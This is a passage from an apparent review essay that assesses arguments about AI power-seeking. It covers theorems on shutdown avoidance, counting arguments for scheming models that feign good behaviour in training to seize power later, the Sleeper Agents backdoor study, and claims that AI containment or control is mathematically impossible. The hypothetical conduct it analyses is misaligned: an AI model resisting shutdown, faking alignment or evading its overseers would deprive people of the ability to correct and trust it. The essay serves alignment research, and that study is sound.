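The disagreement stems from Gallow's third constraint, which makes the value of each world unrelated to the values of similar worlds. Under this constraint, the ability to make larger changes doesn't help Sia unless it also brings more choices. Similarly, someone looking for the best possible meal could try ten restaurants on one street or ten across the city. The wider search will usually find a better one if restaurants on the same street tend to be alike, but it has no advantage if they are no more alike than any others. The commenter drew utility functions from a distribution that can give similar worlds similar values. Most goals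 people can name also value similar worlds similarly, so the commenter's version seems closer to the goals a real system would have.

*The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow differently, by deriving an incentive to persist from premises that don't involve random goals. But it concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

### Some truth, limited use

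Tarsney also assumes we don't know an agent's goals, but does not require the values of different outcomes to be unrelated. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed number of outcomes. Tarsney assumes that it maximizes expected utility, but doubts that coherence arguments justify this assumption. A *random agent* has a utility function that could be anything except indifferent between all outcomes, with no outcome favoured in advance.

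In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. In the simplest case, one position offers every option that another does, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random preferences is then more likely than not to choose the position with more options. If that position extends the other in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

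Survival roughly fits the definition of inclusion, because a living agent could get nearly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal. Tarsney admits that these applications are somewhat idealized, and that almost every real choice rules something out. Relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, makes more positions comparable, but not all of them.

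Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can work as a prediction. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise any one to a probability of 1/4, and each of the others has a probability of 1/12. Which position is more attractive depends on how hard the agent is to please:

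| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Only one outcome is any good (worth 1, the rest 0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Only one outcome is bad (worth 0, the rest 1) | 1 | 11/12 |

Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can predict which position a random agent will choose.

The uncertainty shrinks when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected utility maximizer could be in a better position, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Even so, the attempt may not be worth the risk. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.3, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 30%, but if they are worth 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to reveal little about agents in a world like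 today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power is usually very risky.

One agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. If friends will all eat whatever pizza any one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Agents usually compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves for future work the question of when a power-seeking agent will try to take power from others.

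### Trained agents

Turner and colleagues left it to later researchers to extend their results from optimal policies to trained ones. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is the most direct attempt. It partly answers Thorstad's complaint about permuted values, because it counts only goals consistent with the agent's training.

Training does not always determine which goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, so its behaviour fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They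 assume that the agent learns one of these at random.

The agent may then face a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. The rewards of unfamiliar states made no difference in training, so swapping them turns one training-compatible goal into another. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, the shutdown reward can be swapped with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. Carrying on then lets the agent collect again and again a reward that it would have collected only once by shutting down. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least four fifths when there are four.

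Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about the distant future.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

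The proof depends on the ban on negative rewards. Suppose an agent gets −5 for shutting down and −1 for each visit to a room, which it will visit ten times if it carries on. It prefers to shut down, because −5 is better than −10. Exchanging the two rewards makes shutting down worth −1 and carrying on worth −50, so the agent still prefers to shut down and the proof fails.

The theorem's setting also requires that the agent never encountered the shutdown state in training, so the theorem doesn't cover a system that developers have trained to accept shutdown.

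Random selection is the hardest assumption to accept. It implies that an agent trained not to rob people in a thousand streets would be as likely as not to favour robbery in a street it had never seen. Real training generalizes better than that, although CoinRun shows that it may not generalize as developers intend. Gallow's model also treats the values of different outcomes as unrelated, but the assumption makes power-seeking look less likely in that model, while it makes shutdown avoidance look more likely here. The counting argument for scheming faces a similar dispute over which goals training favours.

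### The missing premises

To get from these theorems to human disempowerment, a defender needs at least four further premises.

1. *The system plans towards goals in the outside world.* If it cares mainly about its own sequence of actions, or only about finishing the task in hand, avoiding shutdown may do nothing for it.
2. *Training leaves it with goals that outweigh its concern for human control.* A small error isn't enough, since a system that slightly overvalues green tea is harmless. Thorstad describes two errors that would be large enough: the system might see far too little wrong with disempowering people, or it might want something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.
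3. *Its goals conflict with people's.* Otherwise, like the friends ordering pizza, it could have all the power it needed without taking any from us.
4. *The attempt is worth the risk.* This depends on the system's chance of success and on how well it could do without trying.

Researchers have argued for some of these premises separately. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Ngo and colleagues, argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, so it would earn high rewards, which would strengthen those goals. Because this claim is about how training changes a system, researchers can look for evidence of it in existing systems.

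The second premise is the most disputed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith expects that systems which plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will, by default, act on their incentives to seek power. But Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that training them not to won't be very hard. Human evolution often rewarded the pursuit of power, and nobody was trying to prevent it, whereas AI developers can try.

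## Counting possible goals to predict scheming

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random among the goals that fit a system's behaviour. The best-known argument for expecting AI systems to scheme relies on a similar assumption, and its critics have focused on that assumption. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the fullest account of the argument. Carlsmith considers a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training, and has learned long real-world tasks by the standard methods of the time. He estimates a chance of about 25% that such a model would be performing well in training largely to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

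### The strict argument and the hazy one

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, which is roughly the stretch of activity that training scores. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that would score well:

- A model that wants gold coins in the episode, as its developers intended.
- A model that wants something else that nearly always comes with the coins.
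- A model that wants the reward itself.
- A schemer, which wants something in the longer term, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time. It collects coins because doing well in training will help it get paperclips later, for example by keeping the developers from changing its goal.

Gold coins, their close substitutes and reward are all specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness. So there are more ways to score well as a schemer than as any other kind of model, and, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the *strict counting argument*. The argument assumes that scheming works, which Carlsmith doubts because training might keep changing a model's goals however well it behaves.

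The strict argument counts only the goals that earn high reward, so it allows for some selection. This makes it better than the cruder argument that an AI system's goals will probably be bad because most possible goals are bad. The cruder reasoning would also imply that nobody could build a car, because most arrangements of car parts are not a car.

Even so, Carlsmith does not rely on this argument, because it assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the models that remain. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Carlsmith relies more on a *hazy counting argument*: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a good reason to think training will avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters in this version, because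 Carlsmith would not take a single odd motive as seriously, such as a model playing along in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises. Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is "unprincipled and informal".

### Two counts of the same goals

The claim that most goals lead to scheming has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to weigh the goals. Suppose only twelve goals would earn high reward: coins, a close substitute for coins, reward itself, and nine long-term goals that would each produce a schemer. If each goal is equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 9/12, or 75%. But if the long-term goals are grouped as one kind of model, the other three goals count as one kind each, and all four kinds are equally likely, the same nine goals give only a 25% chance of a schemer.

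What matters is the number of goals multiplied by their weights:

odds of a schemer = (number of scheming goals ÷ number of other goals) × (average weight of a scheming goal ÷ average weight of another goal).

The first ratio in this example is 3, so a schemer is the less likely result if training favours the average non-scheming goal by more than 3 to 1. Thorstad made a similar objection to permuted values, arguing that a list of the values an agent might have had doesn't show how easily it could have acquired them.

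Even if far more possible goals lead to scheming than don't, training may select against scheming strongly enough to offset the difference. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical case with 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and as Carlsmith understands it, a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

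Real goals are harder to count than the twelve in the example. Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals is ill-defined and seems infinite, so it needs a *measure*, a rule that says how much of the space each region takes up. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much depends on that rule. The puzzle involves an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random chord, a straight line from one point on the edge to another. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

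| How to pick the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the edge | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method spreads the probability evenly over something different, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. Likewise, predicting an AI system's goals requires specifying how training works.

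### The same argument about overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) attacks the argument by using its form to reach a false conclusion. A neural network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitted network can do almost anything with them. There are therefore "more" overfitted networks, so by the argument's reasoning, training should nearly always produce one.

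One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has about 430 million digits. Only one in 19,999 of these functions gives the right answer to any particular new problem, and the share that gets more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this task generalize to new problems. Wider networks can compute more of the functions that fail on new problems, but they usually generalize better than narrow ones.

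Networks can overfit, so an inability to do so isn't the explanation either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training avoided such networks and produced one with fairly similar parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does) that scored 98.5%.

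Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. It works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But it wrongly predicts that dice will often balance on a corner if we apply it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, and it gives every event a probability of 50% if we apply it to whether the event happens or not. Many philosophers have concluded that the principle is false.

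A defender could apply the principle only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. If an AI system's goals explain its behaviour, it might be justified to count goals but not behaviours, and the comparison with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope answer that behaviour is more fundamental, and that a "goal" is only a convenient summary of it. Carlsmith replies that people act on goals they represent explicitly, as when someone books a flight because they want to go to New York. But he agrees that if AI systems have goals only in a looser sense, scheming is a much stranger hypothesis.

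### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had made a counting argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He sorted well-behaved models into three types, named after Christ, who wants what God wants, Martin Luther, who follows the Bible, and Blaise Pascal, who obeys for reasons of his own. He argued that there is essentially one possible model of the first type but many of the third. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger said that Belrose and Pope had refuted an argument that counts functions, which was never the intended one, and that the right thing to count is programs.

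Suppose a program is written by tossing a coin for each bit, without end, and the computer ignores the bits it doesn't need. A program that needs *n* particular bits then has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs get more weight. This changes the result for overfitting. Suppose a rule for addition takes 10 bits, while a program that memorizes the examples takes 20 bits plus another 5 to fix its answers to new problems. There are 32 such memorizers, each with probability 2⁻²⁵, for a total of 2⁻²⁰. The rule has probability 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousand times as much. Each extra bit for new answers would double the number of memorizers but halve the probability of each, so their total probability would stay the same.

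Hubinger then applied the same method to scheming. If the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify, its probability is 2⁻²⁰. If it takes 15 bits to specify that a goal is long-term and 10 more to specify which long-term goal it is, each scheming goal has probability 2⁻²⁵, or 1/32 that of the intended goal. But there are 1,024 scheming goals, so their combined probability is 2⁻¹⁵, or 32 times that of the intended goal. A program-based count can therefore predict scheming without also predicting overfitting. Hubinger also called the absence of overfitting the reason to worry, because it shows that training finds simple patterns, and scheming might be one.

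This is a valid answer to the charge that all counting arguments predict overfitting, but the prediction of scheming depends on the numbers chosen. If specifying a long-term goal took 25 bits instead of 15, the intended goal would be 32 times as likely as all the scheming goals together. Hubinger accepted that one could dispute the 15-bit figure. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the discussion, noticed that the calculation also includes only one goal that earns high reward without scheming. With 64 such goals of 20 bits each, the non-schemers would be twice as likely as the schemers. Hubinger replied that this was "exactly right", and that the model was meant to be as simple as possible.

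Belrose had two objections to Hubinger's model. First, giving short programs exponentially more weight is a substantial assumption about what is likely, not indifference. Second, Belrose considered the model unrealistic because its assumption is about random programs, and saw no reason to expect neural networks to behave like them. Belrose was researching the sense in which networks favour "simple" functions, and would have been "shocked" if it had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Carlsmith had already complained that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what "simplicity" means and how training is supposed to select for it.

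Hubinger called the model a reasonable first approximation and compared the mathematics to a proof checker, which confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that they are true. One critic in the discussion thought the formality had only obscured the case for scheming or given it "unearned credibility". The calculation was of some use because it exposed the hidden assumption Greenblatt found, but it can't supply the bit lengths that determine the answer.

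### What the overfitting evidence shows

Carlsmith defended the hazy argument differently, without any claim about programs. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. They then learn that he spent a day off playing golf, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting leisure activities would have misled them about that day, but it's unclear why this should change their guess about the restaurant. Similarly, someone might once have reasonably expected networks to overfit, and being wrong about that wouldn't give them much reason to rule out scheming.

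Carlsmith also thought that Belrose and Pope should have given readers an alternative to the principle of indifference. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems right to give each of them about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. A critic who rejects all such reasoning has to explain why it seems right in this case but is wrong for schemers.

The evidence on overfitting would count against scheming if overfitting and scheming both lacked some property that training favours. Carlsmith asked what that property would be. It can't just be consistency between training and later use, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both. It might be simplicity, but the two sides also disagree about whether simplicity favours schemers.

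Belrose and Pope wrote that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalizing the way people want, because otherwise it would not be economically useful. A commenter compared this to saying that the laws of ballistics must favour the targets that gunners want to hit. Gunners hit their targets because they have learned how projectiles fly, and developers have likewise learned to adjust their data and methods until a network generalizes well. What developers have learned may not apply to systems that know they are in training.

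### How far the two sides converged

Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work. John Wentworth, who has used counting arguments himself, wrote that Belrose and Pope had refuted a mediocre but fairly common version, but he thought there was a better one based on how networks compress what they learn. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) also attacked the count of functions, and added that rejecting it removes a common reason to expect scheming but doesn't prove scheming impossible. A commenter on Turner's essay objected that Hubinger and others had never endorsed that count. It was easy to misread Hubinger this way, because when someone at his talk asked whether "model space" meant a network's behaviour or its parameters, he answered that it could mean either.

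Hubinger and Belrose also partly agreed on what to count instead. Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, so behaviour produced by more settings is more likely to appear. Hubinger accepted counting parameter settings but thought nobody yet understood them well enough to do it. Belrose said a correct calculation would use the actual probabilities with which developers set a network's parameters before training. Belrose wouldn't call that a counting argument, because it doesn't rely on indifference.

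Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, while Greenblatt put it at about 25%. Justifying a figure as low as 0.1% requires positive evidence that training avoids scheming, and refuting an argument for scheming doesn't provide that. Carlsmith pointed out that Belrose and Pope's essay also left out two other arguments for scheming, which depend on the path training takes as well as on where it could end up.

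Belrose and Pope also offered some positive evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could misbehave undetected. A commenter replied that these points apply to a single pass through a network, and that systems built on language models could already reason in long chains by running the network many times. This weakens the evidence considerably, since such systems are the ones people worry about.

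*Counting arguments in AI safety* treats counts as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train systems. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space of goals, however one measured it. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and gave an example from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produced legs anyway because they were useful.

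### Evidence that could supply the weights

Belrose's proposal suggests an experiment in which researchers generate many small networks with random parameters, keep those that do well on a task, and record how often each kind of behaviour appears on new inputs. On one view, training produces each kind of behaviour about as often as this sampling does. Researchers could test that by training networks on the same task and comparing the results. The method would be impractical for a large model, because almost no random setting of its parameters would do anything useful.

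Researchers could also measure how much extra reasoning scheming requires. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal and keep checking for a chance to act on that goal, while a model whose only goal is to collect coins can simply collect them. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs any advantage of having a simpler goal. If so, developers could increase the disadvantage by giving models less time to think or by making them reason in text that people can read.

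The order in which a model learns things also matters. Until it understands that it is in training, it has no reason to fake good behaviour, so training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. Evidence about when models gain this understanding would help show how many such goals survive.

Hubinger cited his own experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained models to behave badly when they saw a certain trigger. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger took this as strong evidence that training does not naturally remove such reasoning. A critic answered that the researchers had put the reasoning there themselves, and that reasoning which arose as a means to some other goal might respond differently to safety training. The counting argument is about how often scheming starts, while the experiment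 is evidence about whether it would last once it had started.

The most direct approach would be to train many models in the same way from different random starting points and count how many become schemers. Experiments already do something similar for models that seek reward for its own sake. Schemers are harder to count because they would try to pass any test they recognized. Researchers would need to examine the models' internals or give them opportunities to misbehave that the models couldn't tell from real ones.

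## Claims that safe or general AI is impossible

If developers could check a finished system for dangerous behaviour before running it, they would not need to estimate how often training produces schemers. Several authors argue that mathematics rules out such a check. Some go further and argue that nobody can control advanced AI, or that nobody can build human-like AI by training it on data. These arguments support opposite conclusions, either that there is little to fear from general AI because it is impossible, or that nobody should build advanced AI because it cannot be made safe. Most of the arguments start from undisputed theorems in computer science.

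### The halting problem

A program *halts* if it eventually stops instead of running forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write another program, D, which takes the code of any program and runs H to check whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. D then runs forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicted, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as described.

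The halting problem is *undecidable*, which means that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually halts. The term applies only to infinite families of questions. For one particular program and input, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. Finding out which one is correct can still be very hard. A few lines of code can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to show that this search never halts.

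Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no program can determine for every program whether it correctly identifies prime numbers. The theorem doesn't cover properties of *how* a program works, and some of these can be decided. For example, one can check whether a program halts on a given input within 100 steps by running it for 100 steps.

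### From a safety checker to a halting checker

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to superintelligence. Suppose there is a perfect safety checker that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether running them will harm humans. Someone who wants to know whether a program T halts on input I can then write this:

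```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run(T, I)
    harm_humans()
```

The first line does no harm, because T has no connection to the outside world. The second line does harm, but the program reaches it only if T halts. So `halt_harm` is harmful exactly when T halts on I. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether T halts on I without anyone running `halt_harm`. No program can determine this for every T and I, so a perfect safety checker cannot exist.

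This proof is correct, but it is about all programs, and the conclusion is about superintelligent ones. To connect the two, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and that it has at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that containing it is "incomputable". They also reject the obvious alternative of building only restricted programs that people can verify, because they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must take in the state of the world and couldn't work under such restrictions.

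This argument uses "contain" in an unusual sense. A machine is "containable" if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. A machine that never leaves a sealed vault is not contained in this sense, because the vault also blocks harmless actions. The definition is misleading, since most readers would take the paper's title to mean that the machine will get out.

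The paper's wording became more careful between preprint and publication, although its theorem and proof did not change and its title kept the unqualified "cannot". The 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued that "such containment" is impossible in principle. In the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021, the abstract says "total containment" instead. The published version also explains that the halting problem doesn't make every program unpredictable. It notes that approximate solutions exist, so in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful.

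A checker's errors can all be false alarms. If it approves only programs it can prove harmless and rejects everything else, it never approves a harmful one. Turing's result implies only that such a checker will also reject some harmless programs.

### Which program to build

Press coverage of the published paper prompted a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. No procedure can judge every program, but engineers choose which program to write. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system does what its specification requires. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but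 Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

Alfonseca and colleagues have a better argument than this reply might suggest, because choosing a particular program doesn't help if that program can be made to behave like any other. Suppose developers build just one program, which runs any code it receives and can also harm people. No checker can tell for every input whether that program will do harm.

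CSER answers that developers need not build an AI system that runs arbitrary code. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people don't pick programs at random. Software can also run strangers' code without predicting what it will do. A web browser runs code from every page it opens, but denies that code access to most of the computer and can stop it if it takes too long. Restricting an AI agent in this way is harder because its useful and harmful actions may use the same permissions. For example, an agent that can send useful emails can also send fraudulent ones. CSER concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and calls this "a great potential source of risk".

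Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, found a more technical fault, a misuse of Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that nobody could reliably tell whether a machine is superintelligent, because by Rice's theorem any property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. (CSER states the theorem just as loosely.) But the theorem covers only properties of a program's inputs and outputs, and intelligence probably depends on speed as well. A program that takes a billion years to find a chess move is less intelligent than one that finds the same move in a second. Fox calls the inference a logical error and concludes that whether superintelligence can be reliably detected is an open question.

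Containment may also depend on more than outputs. Fox imagines a program that writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then does its normal work. It has the same outputs as a program that never touches the secret, but anyone watching the memory could read the secret. If containment also requires preventing such leaks, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether it is decidable, though Fox still suspects it is undecidable. The correction leaves the `halt_harm` proof intact, because that proof relies directly on the halting problem.

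### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, tried to turn the point about choosing programs into a design. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, they first prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always gives acceptable outputs. They assume that a *judge function* already exists, which takes an input and an output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They propose building systems only from parts that people have proved safe, combining them in ways that preserve the proof, and guaranteeing that every system halts.

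Many neural networks already meet the second condition. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stops. If its inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could run the network on each one and ask the judge about the result. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input would usually take too long. With 100-bit inputs, about a dozen characters of text, a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need around 40 trillion years.

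Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The judge examines the system's output, and if the judge rejects it, the system gives a harmless default answer instead. This requires only one check each time the system runs. It works because the system always halts, so there is always an output to examine. A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. If the model runs in a loop as an agent, halting is no longer guaranteed unless the loop has a limit too.

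Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make its safety decidable. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run T for *n* steps, and do harm if T has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input exactly when T never halts, so a checker that could handle all such programs would solve the halting problem. Decidability also requires a limit on the length of the inputs, which the network example has.

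The published version of the paper has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but Melo and colleagues resolve a narrower problem. They acknowledge that a system that halts isn't necessarily aligned and that checking it may take far too long. The filter also depends on its judge, and writing a judge that can recognize every harmful output is most of the alignment problem. Still, their construction is a clear counterexample to the idea that undecidability prevents people from building any system with a guarantee.

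### Yampolskiy's case against control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a much broader claim, which first appeared in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car responds when a passenger tells it to stop:

- *Explicit*: it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
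- *Implicit*: it pulls over at the first safe place.
- *Aligned*: it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- *Delegated*: it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four kinds of control (explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated) provides both safety and control "with 100% certainty". He uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. If someone orders an AI system to "Disobey!", obeying the order means disobeying it, and disobeying it means obeying it, so the system fails to follow the order either way. He argues that, under delegated control, a superintelligent adviser would need values different from ours to be of any use to us, and would end up imposing them. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor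 control.

The paradox shows that no agent, including a soldier or a dog, can follow every possible order. It doesn't show that this is dangerous, since a car that replies that the order makes no sense is as safe as it was before. The argument about advisers leaves out the kind people most often want, one who shares their aims and knows more, such as a navigator who helps a driver reach the destination they both want.

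Yampolskiy has judged the argument more cautiously elsewhere. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list dozens of impossibility theorems and grade how well each has been proved. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as proved, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". They also find that some of the theorems rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use, and conclude that the results based on logic and computability rule out "100%-guarantees for security". That conclusion is well supported, but it is much weaker than the claim that AI is uncontrollable.

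The 2022 paper also cites theorems from other fields as evidence, including the good regulator theorem, whose proof establishes much less than its title suggests. Together, these theorems don't prove the general claim, because each rules out a particular kind of perfection, and a system could be imperfect in all these ways and still be safe enough to use.

Yampolskiy's best argument is about the burden of proof. Nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, even in principle, and computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before investing heavily in it. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible, and engineers have built many reliable things without first proving that they could. Yampolskiy also thinks that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when failure could mean extinction. That depends on how large the remaining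 risk is, which none of the theorems can measure.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* repeats both the paradox and the computability argument as proof that complete containment is unattainable. It recommends that work focus on monitoring, verification and human oversight instead of perfect containment. CSER rejects the claim of impossibility but also recommends continuing with verification and safety research.

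### From one agent to all of them

A team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London revived the computability argument in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), announces "a mathematical proof of the inevitability of misalignment". The proof is in the paper's *Supplementary Information*.

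The argument concerns whether an AI agent's outputs eventually settle down, which the paper calls convergence. Given a program M and input *x*, the proof constructs an agent that simulates M on *x* as part of its internal processing. The agent's outputs become constant if M halts and keep changing if it doesn't, so a method for deciding whether such agents converge would solve the halting problem. So far this is the same construction as `halt_harm`, with "settles down" in place of "harms humans", and it correctly shows that no program can decide convergence for every agent.

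Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that whether an agent converges is undecidable for the agent they constructed "and by extension, any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent based on a large language model. The extension doesn't follow, because the construction shows only that the class of all agents includes some hard cases. It doesn't show that the question is undecidable for an agent that doesn't simulate arbitrary programs. For example, an agent that gives the same answer to every question converges.

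Convergence is also different from alignment. An agent's outputs might settle on something terrible, or keep changing while always remaining harmless. The supplement argues that an AI system can't be steered because it can't be predicted, but people often control things they can't predict. A dog's owner can't predict its path around a fenced garden but can be confident that it will stay inside. A system might also be aligned even if nobody could ever prove it.

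The paper's statement of significance makes a more defensible claim, which applies only if AI systems become general enough to carry out any computation. No general method can guarantee perfect alignment for such systems, and adding a second system to supervise the first raises the same question about the supervisor. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* stays close to this claim, describing "perfect guaranteed alignment" as impossible. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* omits the word "guaranteed" and suggests that, if the team is right, much of AI safety research is pursuing a goal that doesn't exist.

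The paper's remedy is to let many AI systems with different goals keep one another in check. To support it, the team ran ten debates on ethical questions, with a total of 1,029 comments. In some, a human tried to provoke commercial models such as ChatGPT. In others, openly available models argued among themselves, with two acting as provocateurs. The open models changed their opinions more often and expressed a wider range of ideas. But the two groups had different provocateurs, so the difference may not be due to the models. More importantly, changes of opinion in a debate don't show that one system can prevent another from doing harm.

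The mathematics behind the remedy is also weak. According to the supplement, the probability of *all* agents behaving harmfully falls exponentially with their number if their goals are unrelated. If three independent agents each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all three do is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is 27%. Adding agents improves safety only if the good ones can stop a bad one. Also, agents trained on similar data may well fail together.

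### An argument from evolution

*The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023), a LessWrong post by the user Remmelt, gives a different argument, which Remmelt credits to Forrest Landry. It is about "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning AI that can maintain itself and manufacture its own parts without people. The post separates two claims. The weaker claim is that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below any reasonable limit. The stronger claim is that extinction becomes certain over the long term.

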